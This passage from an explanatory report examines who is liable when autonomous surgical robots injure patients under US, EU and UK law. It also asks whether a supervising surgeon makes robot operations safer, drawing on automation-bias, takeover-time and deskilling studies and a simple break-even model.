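Vicarious liability covers people, and Berz points out that AI systems are tools that distant companies design and control, not employees. If a trainee's carelessness harms a patient during a gallbladder operation, the hospital has to pay. When a robot takes the trainee's place, the patient loses that claim and has to find another, because a robot can't be careless in the legal sense.

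The obvious replacement is product liability, a maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defective product. It is often "strict", which means that the patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. The defect may be in a single unit, the design, or the warnings. Makers of medical devices normally satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who knows the device and the patient and can explain the risks.

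### How American courts have treated surgical robots

In the best-known American case about a surgical robot, Scott Bildsten, a urologist in Washington State, used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate in September 2008. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Intuitive, the robot's maker, advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more, or who had previously had surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. The surgery tore his rectum and left him incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later.

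The surgeon, Bildsten, and the hospital settled before the trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. One of its witnesses, another urologist, told the jury that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning him. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. The hospital had cleared Bildsten after two supervised operations, although experts testified that surgeons don't become confident with the robot until they have done 150 to 250. The judges compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. They also ruled that strict liability applied to the warnings.

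The decision was a limited victory for patients. The Washington Supreme Court also allowed the next jury to consider whether Bildsten's negligence was a "superseding cause", an independent event that would relieve Intuitive of liability. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, Miller (2017) called even the duty to warn hospitals a significant and unwarranted expansion of the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the case as an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. Both were writing from the manufacturers' side, but the ruling does bind only Washington's courts.

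Its reasoning would apply well to autonomous robots. A hospital would have to decide which patients a robot could operate on and how many robots each surgeon should watch. It couldn't make either decision sensibly if the maker had told only the surgeon that the recordings used to train the robot included no cases with crossing arteries.

Patients can also lose in court because they can't explain what the machine did. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, a Pennsylvania case, a da Vinci robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation, and the surgical team finished without it. The patient blamed the robot for his later injuries, but he had no expert to say what was wrong with it or how the fault had harmed him. In 2009 a federal judge ruled for Intuitive without a trial.

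Federal approval of a device can stop a claim even earlier. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that if a device has gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, patients can't use state law to demand a safer design or stronger warnings than the agency approved. They can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements. This limit generally doesn't apply to devices that reached the market by an easier route, based on their similarity to an existing device. The da Vinci took that route, so Taylor's family could sue its maker.

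Khanna, Raison and colleagues report in *At the cutting edge* (2025) that the FDA has put most surgical robots in its moderate-risk class. They suggest that more autonomous robots may belong in the high-risk class, which has stricter evaluation before sale. Stricter evaluation would probably make the robots safer, but it could also take away most of a patient's claims against the maker. If there were also no operating surgeon to sue, the patient would have to rely on showing that the hospital had been careless.

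### California's AB 316 and the new European directive

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. A surgeon can still argue that she took reasonable care, and a maker can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The maker and the hospital can also still argue that somebody else was partly at fault, including each other.

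The European Union has changed its law much more. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive counts software as a product (Council of the EU, 2024). A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and the maker has to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it was not careless. The preamble adds that a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

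Some of the provisions bear directly on robots supervised by a surgeon. A maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a third party, such as the surgeon, also contributed to the injury, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the surgeon or the hospital afterwards under national law. Listing a defective product's dangers doesn't make it safe. The maker also has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the preamble gives the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. A company would therefore struggle to defend a robot that is safe only while the surgeon is watching it.

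The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient has a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. If proof would still be excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the patient only has to show that a defect was likely and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The preamble would also let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, which could matter a great deal when thousands of robots run the same software.

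Makers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence might excuse the maker of a robot that cut the wrong duct because a reflection happened to resemble something in its training recordings, even though the preamble says that makers should answer for unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to work out how the two fit together. The defence would probably not work for a second such accident, because knowledge gained while the maker still controls the product also counts, and a maker that can update the software still controls it. Countries may also abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

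A robot already in a hospital stays under the old rules, from 1985, unless somebody substantially modifies it. The new directive's preamble treats a substantial software update as putting a new product into service. The gallbladder robot SRT-H runs on a da Vinci, so a company that added similar software to existing da Vincis would probably bring them under the new directive.

The deadline is days away, and some countries aren't ready. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed the necessary law and ten other countries had published drafts. Germany's law takes effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), and also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and software companies. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the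 government of Ireland, where many device makers have factories, had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the delay could affect someone injured in Ireland.

The directive covers only defective products. The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Courts still judge whether a surgeon was negligent under their own country's law. These EU rules don't apply in Britain, but it may adopt similar ones. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, has proposed treating software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The consultation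 runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year.

### The same injury in three operations

If the woman with gallstones wakes up to learn that her main bile duct has been cut, her legal position depends on whether a surgeon or a robot was operating.

| | Surgeon teleoperates the robot | Robot operates while a surgeon watches | Robot operates with no surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
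| Whom she can sue | The surgeon and the hospital, and the maker if the robot malfunctioned | The surgeon, the hospital and the maker | The maker and the hospital, and perhaps the doctor who referred her |
| What she has to prove | That a competent surgeon would have avoided the cut, or that a fault in the robot caused it | That a competent supervisor would have stopped the robot in time, that the hospital arranged the supervision badly, or that the robot was defective | That the robot was defective, or that the hospital was careless in choosing, maintaining or using it |
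| Who holds the evidence | The hospital has the notes and any video, and the maker may have the robot's logs | The hospital has the staffing and training records, and the maker has the test results, the training data and perhaps the logs | Mostly the maker |

With a teleoperated robot, the case would probably turn on whether the surgeon had both tubes in clear view before she clipped anything. She might reply that the robot didn't do what her hands did. *Medical liability in paediatric robotic surgery* (Esposito, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 205 operations on children with a da Vinci and found seven technical problems, none of which injured a patient. In three, the arms lagged behind the controls. In two, a pedal malfunctioned, and in the other two, somebody accidentally disconnected the power cable. The paper treats the disconnected cables as the hospital's responsibility, so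 even when a robot makes no decisions, the patient may have a claim against the surgeon, the manufacturer or the hospital. The patient will probably need records from the time of the operation to know which one to pursue.

Under supervised autonomy, each defendant can blame another. The maker can argue that the surgeon should have pressed the stop button, the surgeon can argue that the robot gave no sign of trouble, and the hospital can argue that it relied on both of them. Esposito and colleagues maintain that surgeons can't delegate their professional liability to an automated system and must be able to step in promptly. That helps the patient, but a court would still have to decide what a competent supervisor would have noticed. Courts normally look to professional practice for this, but there is hardly any for robots that operate on soft tissue, so judges would have to set the standard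 in the first few cases while also applying it to the people involved.

Who pays depends heavily on the country. An American jury might decide that the surgeon's inattention was a superseding cause and that the maker owed nothing. Under the EU directive, the maker of a defective robot would owe the patient the full amount and could then try to recover a share from the surgeon.

Both the surgeon and the maker would want to know what was on her screen in the seconds before the cut. Berz notes that courts may hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. The EU's AI Act requires the logs of a high-risk system to be kept for at least six months. Under the directive, a patient has three years to sue from the time she learns of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and she may not learn of the injury right away, because a bile duct can narrow months after surgery. A hospital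 that deleted its logs after seven months might have complied with the AI Act but no longer have the evidence it needs to defend itself.

If there was no surgeon, the patient would mainly argue that the robot was defective, but one cut duct might not prove it. The maker could point out that its robot injures 0.15% of patients, half the illustrative rate for surgeons, and that no one is entitled to expect perfection. The patient could reply that no one expects a surgical robot to cut the main bile duct. The directive presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction", but its preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. Berz warns that an algorithm's error isn't enough on its own to show a defect, because validated systems make errors too. The patient would have a better case if her artery crossed the duct and the maker's records showed that it had never trained the robot on such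 anatomy. The maker would hold those records, so her chances would depend heavily on whether a court could force the maker to produce them.

In the United States, the FDA's approval might bar this last case. European makers have no such protection, since approval doesn't by itself rule out a defect, as Matheson explains.

### Does liability keep surgeons in charge?

Makers clearly benefit from having a surgeon in control. In the Taylor case, Intuitive's witness blamed the surgeon. A maker could also blame a surgeon who was only supervising the robot, though less convincingly. Jurors might well accept that argument, since Jamjoom and colleagues found that survey respondents still put some of the blame on surgeons who had played no part in the robot's decisions.

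Insurers have their own reason to prefer surgeons. They have decades of claims to use in setting a surgeon's premium, but almost none for a robot that operates on soft tissue by itself. They might charge more for the robot simply because they are unsure of the risk.

Strict liability could make a safer robot more expensive to insure than a surgeon. Take the illustrative injury rates of 0.3% for surgeons and 0.15% for the robot, and suppose, using two numbers I have invented, that each successful claim costs $500,000 and that a quarter of the patients injured by surgeons prove negligence. Claims against surgeons would then cost 0.003 × 0.25 × $500,000, or $375 per operation. If the robot's maker had to pay for every injury, its claims would cost 0.0015 × $500,000, or $750 per operation. The robot would injure half as many patients but cost twice as much in compensation. The extra money would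 go to patients who now bear the cost of their injuries themselves, but a hospital comparing insurance quotes would have a reason to keep the surgeon.

This works only if the surgeon's presence reduces what the maker has to pay. Under the EU directive, it no longer reduces what the maker owes the patient. The maker could still try to recover money from the surgeon's insurer, but that would mean a second legal dispute, with the people who decide whether to use its robots. Hospitals also have to pay the surgeon's salary. If one surgeon spent the whole procedure watching one robot, that could easily outweigh a few hundred dollars of insurance per operation.

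### When refusing the robot becomes negligent

Liability might also push surgeons out. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) makes this argument about diagnosis and adds in a footnote that a similar economic logic applies to robot surgeons. A doctor has to show the skill and judgment of a reasonably competent practitioner. Once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors, a competent practitioner would use it, so a hospital that relied on an unaided doctor would fall below the standard of care. In American states where doctors can still defend themselves by pointing to customary practice, the standard would change later, after most hospitals had adopted the machine. A high price might not prevent the change. An MRI scanner can cost $3 million, but many patients share the expense, and failing to use one is often malpractice.

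By the same reasoning, a doctor who uses the machine but overrules it takes on what Froomkin and colleagues call "a terrible malpractice risk". Suppose the surgeon stops the gallbladder robot because something looks wrong, takes over and cuts the bile duct herself. She would have to explain to a jury why she took over from a machine with half her injury rate. If she had let the robot carry on and it had cut the duct, she could have said that she followed accepted practice, unless any competent surgeon would have noticed the mistake. The surgeon in the room would therefore have a strong legal reason not to intervene.

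Froomkin and colleagues warn that if doctors stopped making independent decisions, new machines would learn mostly from the results of older ones, and better treatments might go undiscovered. They considered shielding doctors from liability for overruling a machine, except in cases of gross negligence, but thought this would encourage too many bad overrides. They prefer to define the standard of care as a machine plus meaningful review by a doctor, though they concede that this would be expensive. Aviation already works somewhat like this. American courts may infer negligence when a pilot switches off the autopilot in a crisis, but the law still requires a pilot in the cockpit.

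On this view, ordinary negligence law would gradually remove the human, and keeping one would require a deliberate change in the rules. Berz disputes that negligence law would have this effect. Berz argues that better average results don't by themselves oblige a doctor to use a machine or defer to it, because a negligence case is about a particular patient, and a machine with better average results can still harm a minority of patients. For example, a surgeon who saw a crossing artery would have had an excellent reason to take over from the robot that did better overall but worse on unusual anatomy.

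Berz argues that doctors could have a duty to follow the machine only after regulators had approved it, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) had endorsed it for that use, and clinicians could get a meaningful explanation of its output. After that, a doctor who declined to use it would need evidence, not just unease, that it was wrong for the patient.

Berz seems right about the law as it stands, but both sides expect a well-established machine to become part of the standard of care, and they differ more about when than whether. In surgery, the requirement for an explanation could cause the longest delay. A surgeon has seconds to judge why a robot is reaching for a tube, and SRT-H's instructions in words describe what it is about to do rather than why. Surgical robots will also spread more slowly than the software Froomkin and colleagues had in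 mind. A hospital could use that software remotely at little cost, but it has to buy a surgical robot, install it and train people to work with it. "Demonstrably better" is also a hard condition to meet when a convincing trial might need more than 31,000 patients.

### Makers that accept liability

Some companies have already offered to take on claims that would otherwise fall on a human. Digital Diagnostics sells an AI that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without an eye specialist. The company carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the AI's errors when clinics use it as instructed. Without such an offer, a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs may be unable to use the product, because she would be answering for a judgment she couldn't check. Doctronic, whose AI renews routine prescriptions in Utah, also has malpractice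 insurance for its AI.

Accepting liability for a surgical robot would be much riskier for its maker. The next eye examination may catch a disease that the last one missed, and a pharmacist may query a mistaken prescription, but nobody can undo a cut. The outcome also depends on what people do before the robot starts, such as exposing both tubes. The maker would presumably accept liability only for suitable patients and properly prepared operations, so there could still be disputes over whether a patient had been suitable. Its promise to pay would also be worth only as much as its insurance. Even at half the surgeons' injury rate, a robot that performed all gallbladder removals in the United States would injure more than 1,100 people a year, and one faulty update could injure many more within days.

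British law on self-driving cars offers a more formal model. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company has to answer to regulators for how each authorised car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for the car's driving while the system is on, but has to take over when the car gives a proper warning. A separate 2018 Act covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim doesn't have to work out whether the driver or the software was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the whole 2024 scheme into force in 2027.

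A surgical version would protect the surgeon while the robot was operating and make her responsible again once she took over. The handover would be the hard part, because a robot can't always stop safely, as a car usually can. If it stops after cutting an artery, the patient keeps bleeding. The law would have to specify how much time and information a surgeon needs before it is fair to hold her responsible for what happens next.

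Jeffrey Singer, a surgeon at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes a simpler rule in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (2026): "Liability should follow control, not tradition." Makers would be liable for defects in the systems they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they control. Singer expects that without a clear rule, courts will fall back on holding surgeons responsible for outcomes they didn't cause.

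The rule is clear when a surgeon teleoperates the robot and when no surgeon takes part. It is less clear when a surgeon supervises an autonomous robot, because her control then depends on details such as how many robots she is watching. The rule could also make surgeons reluctant to intervene, since taking control would make them liable. To avoid that, courts would have to treat a decision not to intervene as something the surgeon controlled, at least when she had a fair chance to act.

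Singer's rule also leaves the patient waiting while the defendants argue about who was in control. Combining it with the British approach to cars would fix this. One insurer would pay the patient promptly, and the surgeon, the hospital and the maker would then divide the bill according to what each had controlled. Nobody would need a surgeon in the room just to have someone to claim against. A hospital free to choose would then pay for a surgeon only if patients insisted on one, or if the surgeon prevented enough injuries to be worth the cost.

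## Whether a supervising surgeon makes a robot's operation safer

A supervising surgeon can make a robot's operation safer only if the robot sometimes makes mistakes and the surgeon notices and corrects them before they do much harm. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, argue that as robots improve, surgeons will operate less and oversee more, and that safety depends on this oversight.

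Robots make mistakes, but the claims that a supervising surgeon would notice and correct them are weaker than they look, partly because she has to do both. If she noticed 60% of the mistakes and corrected 80% of those, she would prevent slightly less than half of the harm. She could also make mistakes of her own. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues themselves mention that many equipment-related failures in surgery seem to come from people, for example from wrong settings.

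### Noticing a mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who rely on automation act on its bad advice and also overlook problems that it hasn't flagged. Overlooking problems would probably matter more in an operating room. A surgeon who had learned to concentrate only when the gallbladder robot SRT-H flagged an error would miss the errors it didn't flag.

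Training doesn't remove the bias. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI output. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* studied people reading X-rays and similar images, and found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. It adds that explanations from the AI don't reliably help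 and can even increase trust in a wrong answer. SRT-H's instructions in words might therefore reassure a surgeon without helping her spot a bad one.

The most encouraging figures come from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy got worse with the AI in only 0.6% of observations, and improved more often than that. In 0.2% of observations, a pathologist replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

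This supports giving pathologists AI, but it is weaker evidence for supervision. A good AI is seldom wrong, so it will seldom mislead even uncritical users, whereas a supervisor's value depends on what she does when the machine is wrong. The pathologists ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer 93 times, but in 81 of those they had also been wrong without it, so bias can't explain those 81. Some cases are hard for both the expert and the machine, and an inflamed gallbladder that leads the robot into error may well mislead the surgeon watching it.

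Automation bias is probably also worse when a surgeon supervises a robot than when a doctor takes an AI's advice. A pathologist has to write down a diagnosis, so the AI's answer has no effect until she adopts it, whereas a robot's action takes effect unless the surgeon stops it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers often measure automation bias by counting how often a wrong output overturns an initially correct judgement. A surgeon watching a robot may never form a judgement of her own to overturn. One remedy would be to have her mark the tube she would clip before the screen shows the robot's choice. This would take a few seconds per tube, and a disagreement would stop the robot before it acted.

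A supervising surgeon's bias is easier to correct than her boredom. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025) cites research on automated driving which suggests that people are bad at monitoring a system for long periods without acting, and tend to trust it too much. Something similar already happens around teleoperated robots. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that staff beside the patient can disengage because the surgeon at the console controls more of the instruments, leaving them less to do. The surgeon, by contrast, can become so absorbed in the screen that she loses track of the room, and the robot's arms can then collide with each other or with an assistant.

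The better a robot operates, the harder it is for a supervising surgeon to stay attentive. If a robot would injure 0.15% of patients without intervention, half the illustrative rate for surgeons, a surgeon who watched it remove 500 gallbladders a year would see a mistake that was about to injure someone roughly once every 16 months. In between, she would see nothing to suggest that watching was necessary. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. A robot with that record would seem authoritative with good reason. Some of the Nashville patients whom Wu and colleagues interviewed worried that their surgeon would rely on the robot too much.

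### Taking over in time

A surgeon who notices a robot's mistake still has to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A surgeon can stop a robot by pressing one button, but may then have to finish the operation by hand.

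It is uncertain how much time a supervising surgeon needs to take control. Levendovics and colleagues cite studies in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing was urgent, depending largely on what else they were doing. Emergencies call for faster reactions, but the strain of working out what is happening can slow people down. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes had its cutting current on for three to five seconds, so a supervisor at the slow end of the drivers' range would have taken control after the appendix was off.

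A supervising surgeon has little more time to respond to bleeding. Suppose a torn artery loses 5 millilitres of blood a second, a rate invented for illustration. After 1.9 seconds the patient has lost about 10 ml, and after 25.7 seconds nearly 130 ml. An adult can easily spare 130 ml, but in keyhole surgery that much blood can hide the tear. The surgeon then has to suction the blood away and guess where the tear is, when 20 seconds earlier she could have seen it and clamped the artery.

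Levendovics and colleagues used the master console of a da Vinci surgical robot to test how drivers take over from a self-driving car. They turned its hand controls into a steering wheel and recruited 15 licensed drivers. While a simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, each driver kept their head out of the console and typed a text message. Then an alarm sounded and the driver was given control. In half of the scenarios, a pedestrian had stepped out and the car was three seconds from hitting them. In the others, the alarm was false, and the researchers penalised unnecessary braking. Surgeons supervising from a console would face much the same problem, since they would have to look in, understand the picture and decide whether the alarm was real. The da Vinci also has a sensor that detects whether the user's head is in the console, so a hospital could easily record whether the supervisor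 had been looking.

Surgeons have some advantages over those drivers. A surgeon can be watching the robot rather than texting, and stopping it before it cuts is much quicker than repairing the damage afterwards. Designers can also give her more time to react. SRT-H places clips before it cuts, and a clip on the wrong tube is usually far easier to correct than a cut. A compulsory pause before each cut would add perhaps a minute to the operation and would help the patient more than a faster supervisor could.

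No published experiment seems to have measured how often surgeons catch an autonomous robot's mistakes, or how quickly they take over. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assisted a surgeon autonomously, mostly by steering the camera. About 62% used artificial models of the body, and the rest used computer simulation or tissue outside the body. The results were mainly favourable. Robots that suctioned blood reduced surgeons' workload, and one camera system cut task time by about a quarter. In one simulation, teams in which people controlled the grippers and an AI controlled the cutting tool succeeded every time.

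These studies support using robots as assistants. But the surgeons in them were operating, which gave them good reason to pay attention, and a low workload helped because they had other work to do. For a supervisor with nothing else to do, a low workload makes it harder to stay attentive. Colan and colleagues also excluded 41 of the 96 papers they read in full because those papers did not report on human factors, so many engineers are building these robots without measuring how they affect the person working beside them.

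The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have SRT-H operate on pig organs, program it to target the wrong tube in a few of them, and record what the supervising surgeons did. The errors would have to be rare enough for the surgeons to get bored, so the study would be slow and take up a lot of their time, but it would need no patients.

Studies of other robots give some indication of what such an experiment might find. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels, and could redirect it when they thought it was in trouble. Novices, intermediates and experts in robotics differed in when they stepped in and how they decided to. A senior surgeon who knows the bile duct well may still be a novice at telling when a robot is about to fail.

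### Doctors with AI and AI alone

Diagnosis offers more direct evidence on whether adding a doctor improves a machine's results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with either the usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so it also did better than the physicians who used it.

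The trial took place in late 2023, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4. A repeat would probably show a wider gap unless doctors have learned to use these systems better. Many reassuring studies of doctors and AI compare doctors who have AI with doctors who don't, so they don't show whether a doctor improves on the AI alone. Even a weak AI can help doctors. On the radiography figures above, an AI would improve people's average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time, the point at which gains of 13.4 points balance losses of 4.8.

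Surgery differs from diagnosis in ways that could make a human supervisor either less useful or more useful. A doctor reading a written case can think for several minutes and change her mind, while a surgeon watching a robot has seconds and can't undo a cut. But a written case gives the doctor and the AI the same information, already selected by somebody else, whereas a surgeon may know things that the robot doesn't. She might remember from the clinic that an operation years ago left the patient with scar tissue, or hear the anaesthetist say that the blood pressure is falling.

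A supervisor is most likely to improve on a good machine when she has information it lacks. If she sees only the same picture the robot sees, she is giving a second opinion on it, which may be worse than the robot's. The person who checks the kidney robot's plans is in roughly that position.

### What happens to a surgeon's skill

Supervisors need to be able to operate so that they can recognise a bad movement and take over from the robot. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* explains that experienced robotic surgeons can do the technical work almost automatically, which leaves them attention for detecting and correcting errors. If robots did most of the operating, surgeons might gradually lose that skill.

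The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

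All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, yet a few months with a helpful tool may have made even them worse. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who expect the AI to point things out become less motivated and focused without it.

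But the comparison between the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest starting rates, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before.

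One figure in the paper fits the deskilling explanation especially poorly. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done *with* the AI, which was lower than their rate before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues take this to mean that earlier trials exaggerated the AI's benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it. That may be right, but a change in the patients or the working day that lowered every detection rate would produce the same result.

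A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before that period and 27.2% after it. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. The less experienced doctors had also gained many months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase.

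The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors probably lost alertness more than skill. That would be little comfort to supervising surgeons, because they would keep working with the robot and the loss would have no chance to fade.

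Neither study shows how much skill a surgeon would lose by giving up operating, because the doctors in Poland and Norway did every colonoscopy themselves and the AI only pointed things out. A surgeon who only watches also stops using her hands, perhaps for years, and her successor might never have operated much. Pilots and musicians need practice to keep their skills, and surgeons probably do too.

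Hospitals could keep supervisors in practice by having them do some operations themselves, but if the robot is safer, this would lead to more injuries. At the illustrative injury rates of 0.3% for surgeons and 0.15% for the robot, a surgeon who did 50 operations a year would cause about one additional injury every 13 years. That seems acceptable in exchange for a surgeon who can take over competently, although the injured patient bears the harm. Practicing on simulators would avoid these injuries, to the extent that the skills carry over to bleeding patients.

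### When supervision does more harm than good

A supervisor may cause an injury by overriding a robot that was doing nothing wrong, for example by stopping it halfway through a correct dissection and taking over. A simple model compares this harm with the harm she prevents.

Let *e* be the share of operations in which the robot makes a mistake that would injure the patient if nobody intervened. The supervisor catches a share *c* of these mistakes and repairs a share *r* of the ones she catches. In the remaining operations she wrongly overrides the robot at a rate *w*, and a share *h* of those overrides injure the patient. Then, per operation,

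harm prevented = *e* × *c* × *r*

harm caused = (1 − *e*) × *w* × *h*

and the two are equal when *e* = *wh* / (*cr* + *wh*). Supervision makes the operation safer only if the robot's error rate is above that value.

Suppose the supervising surgeon catches 60% of the robot's mistakes, repairs 80% of those, wrongly overrides the robot in 1% of operations that are going well, and injures the patient in 30% of those overrides. All four numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them. They give a break-even rate for the robot's mistakes of 0.003 / 0.483, or about 0.6%.

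Supervision makes a robot that errs in 2% of operations safer. Left alone, the robot would injure 200 of 10,000 patients. A supervising surgeon would save 96 of them but injure about 29 others, so 67 fewer people would be harmed. With the robot that errs in only 0.15% of operations, the surgeon would save about 7 of the 15 patients it would injure, but she would injure about 30 others. Supervision would then raise the total from 15 injuries to 38. Surgeons operating by hand would cause 30, so a hospital that switched to the supervised robot would injure more patients than before, even though the robot alone is twice as safe as its surgeons.

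That conclusion depends heavily on the 30% figure. A surgeon who takes over in good time, with a clear view, may continue with an ordinary operation. At the other extreme, she might take over in the middle of a cut, or have to open the abdomen to finish. The table varies this figure and keeps the other three inputs fixed.

| Share of wrongful overrides that injure the patient | Robot error rate above which supervision helps |
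|---|---|
| 30% | 0.62% |
| 10% | 0.21% |
| 3% | 0.06% |
| 0.3% | 0.006% |

In the last row, taking over is no more dangerous than doing the whole operation by hand, and a supervisor would be worth having for any robot anyone is likely to build soon. Whether a very good robot is still worth supervising therefore depends less on how good it is than on how safely a surgeon can take over. Engineers can make takeovers safer by designing the robot to stop at any moment with the tissue secure and the instruments out of the way, so that a nervous surgeon can intervene with little risk to the patient.

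The model treats every injury as equally bad, although a longer scar matters much less than a cut bile duct. It also treats catching mistakes and overriding wrongly as separate, when they go together. A supervisor who is quick to intervene catches more real mistakes but also interrupts more good operations. If her catches and her wrongful overrides both fell to a third, the break-even rate would hardly move. It falls only if she gets better at telling good movements from bad ones, which takes skill and a clear view of what the robot is about to do. Telling her to be more careful might only make her quicker to intervene.

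### Four ways to supervise

Hospitals and makers can arrange supervision in several ways, and each leads to different values in the model.

| Form | How the surgeon notices a mistake | Time she has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | The robot waits while she checks its plan | As long as the patient can wait | Approval becomes a habit |
| Watching one robot | She follows the operation as it happens | Seconds | Her attention drifts |
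| Watching several from afar | Mostly through alarms | Seconds or minutes, if she is free | She misses whatever sets off no alarm |
| Reviewing afterwards | She studies the recording and test results | Too late for the operation itself | The patient may already be hurt |

Approval solves the problem of timing, because nothing happens until the surgeon agrees. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, propose a version in which the surgeon chooses the task, such as stopping a bleed, and the robot works out the movements and carries them out within limits she has approved. She can override it at any moment. That suits a task like removing a growth from the bowel wall, where a person could not sensibly approve every movement of the forceps. It also means that once she has approved the robot's aim, she only watches as it carries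 out the task.

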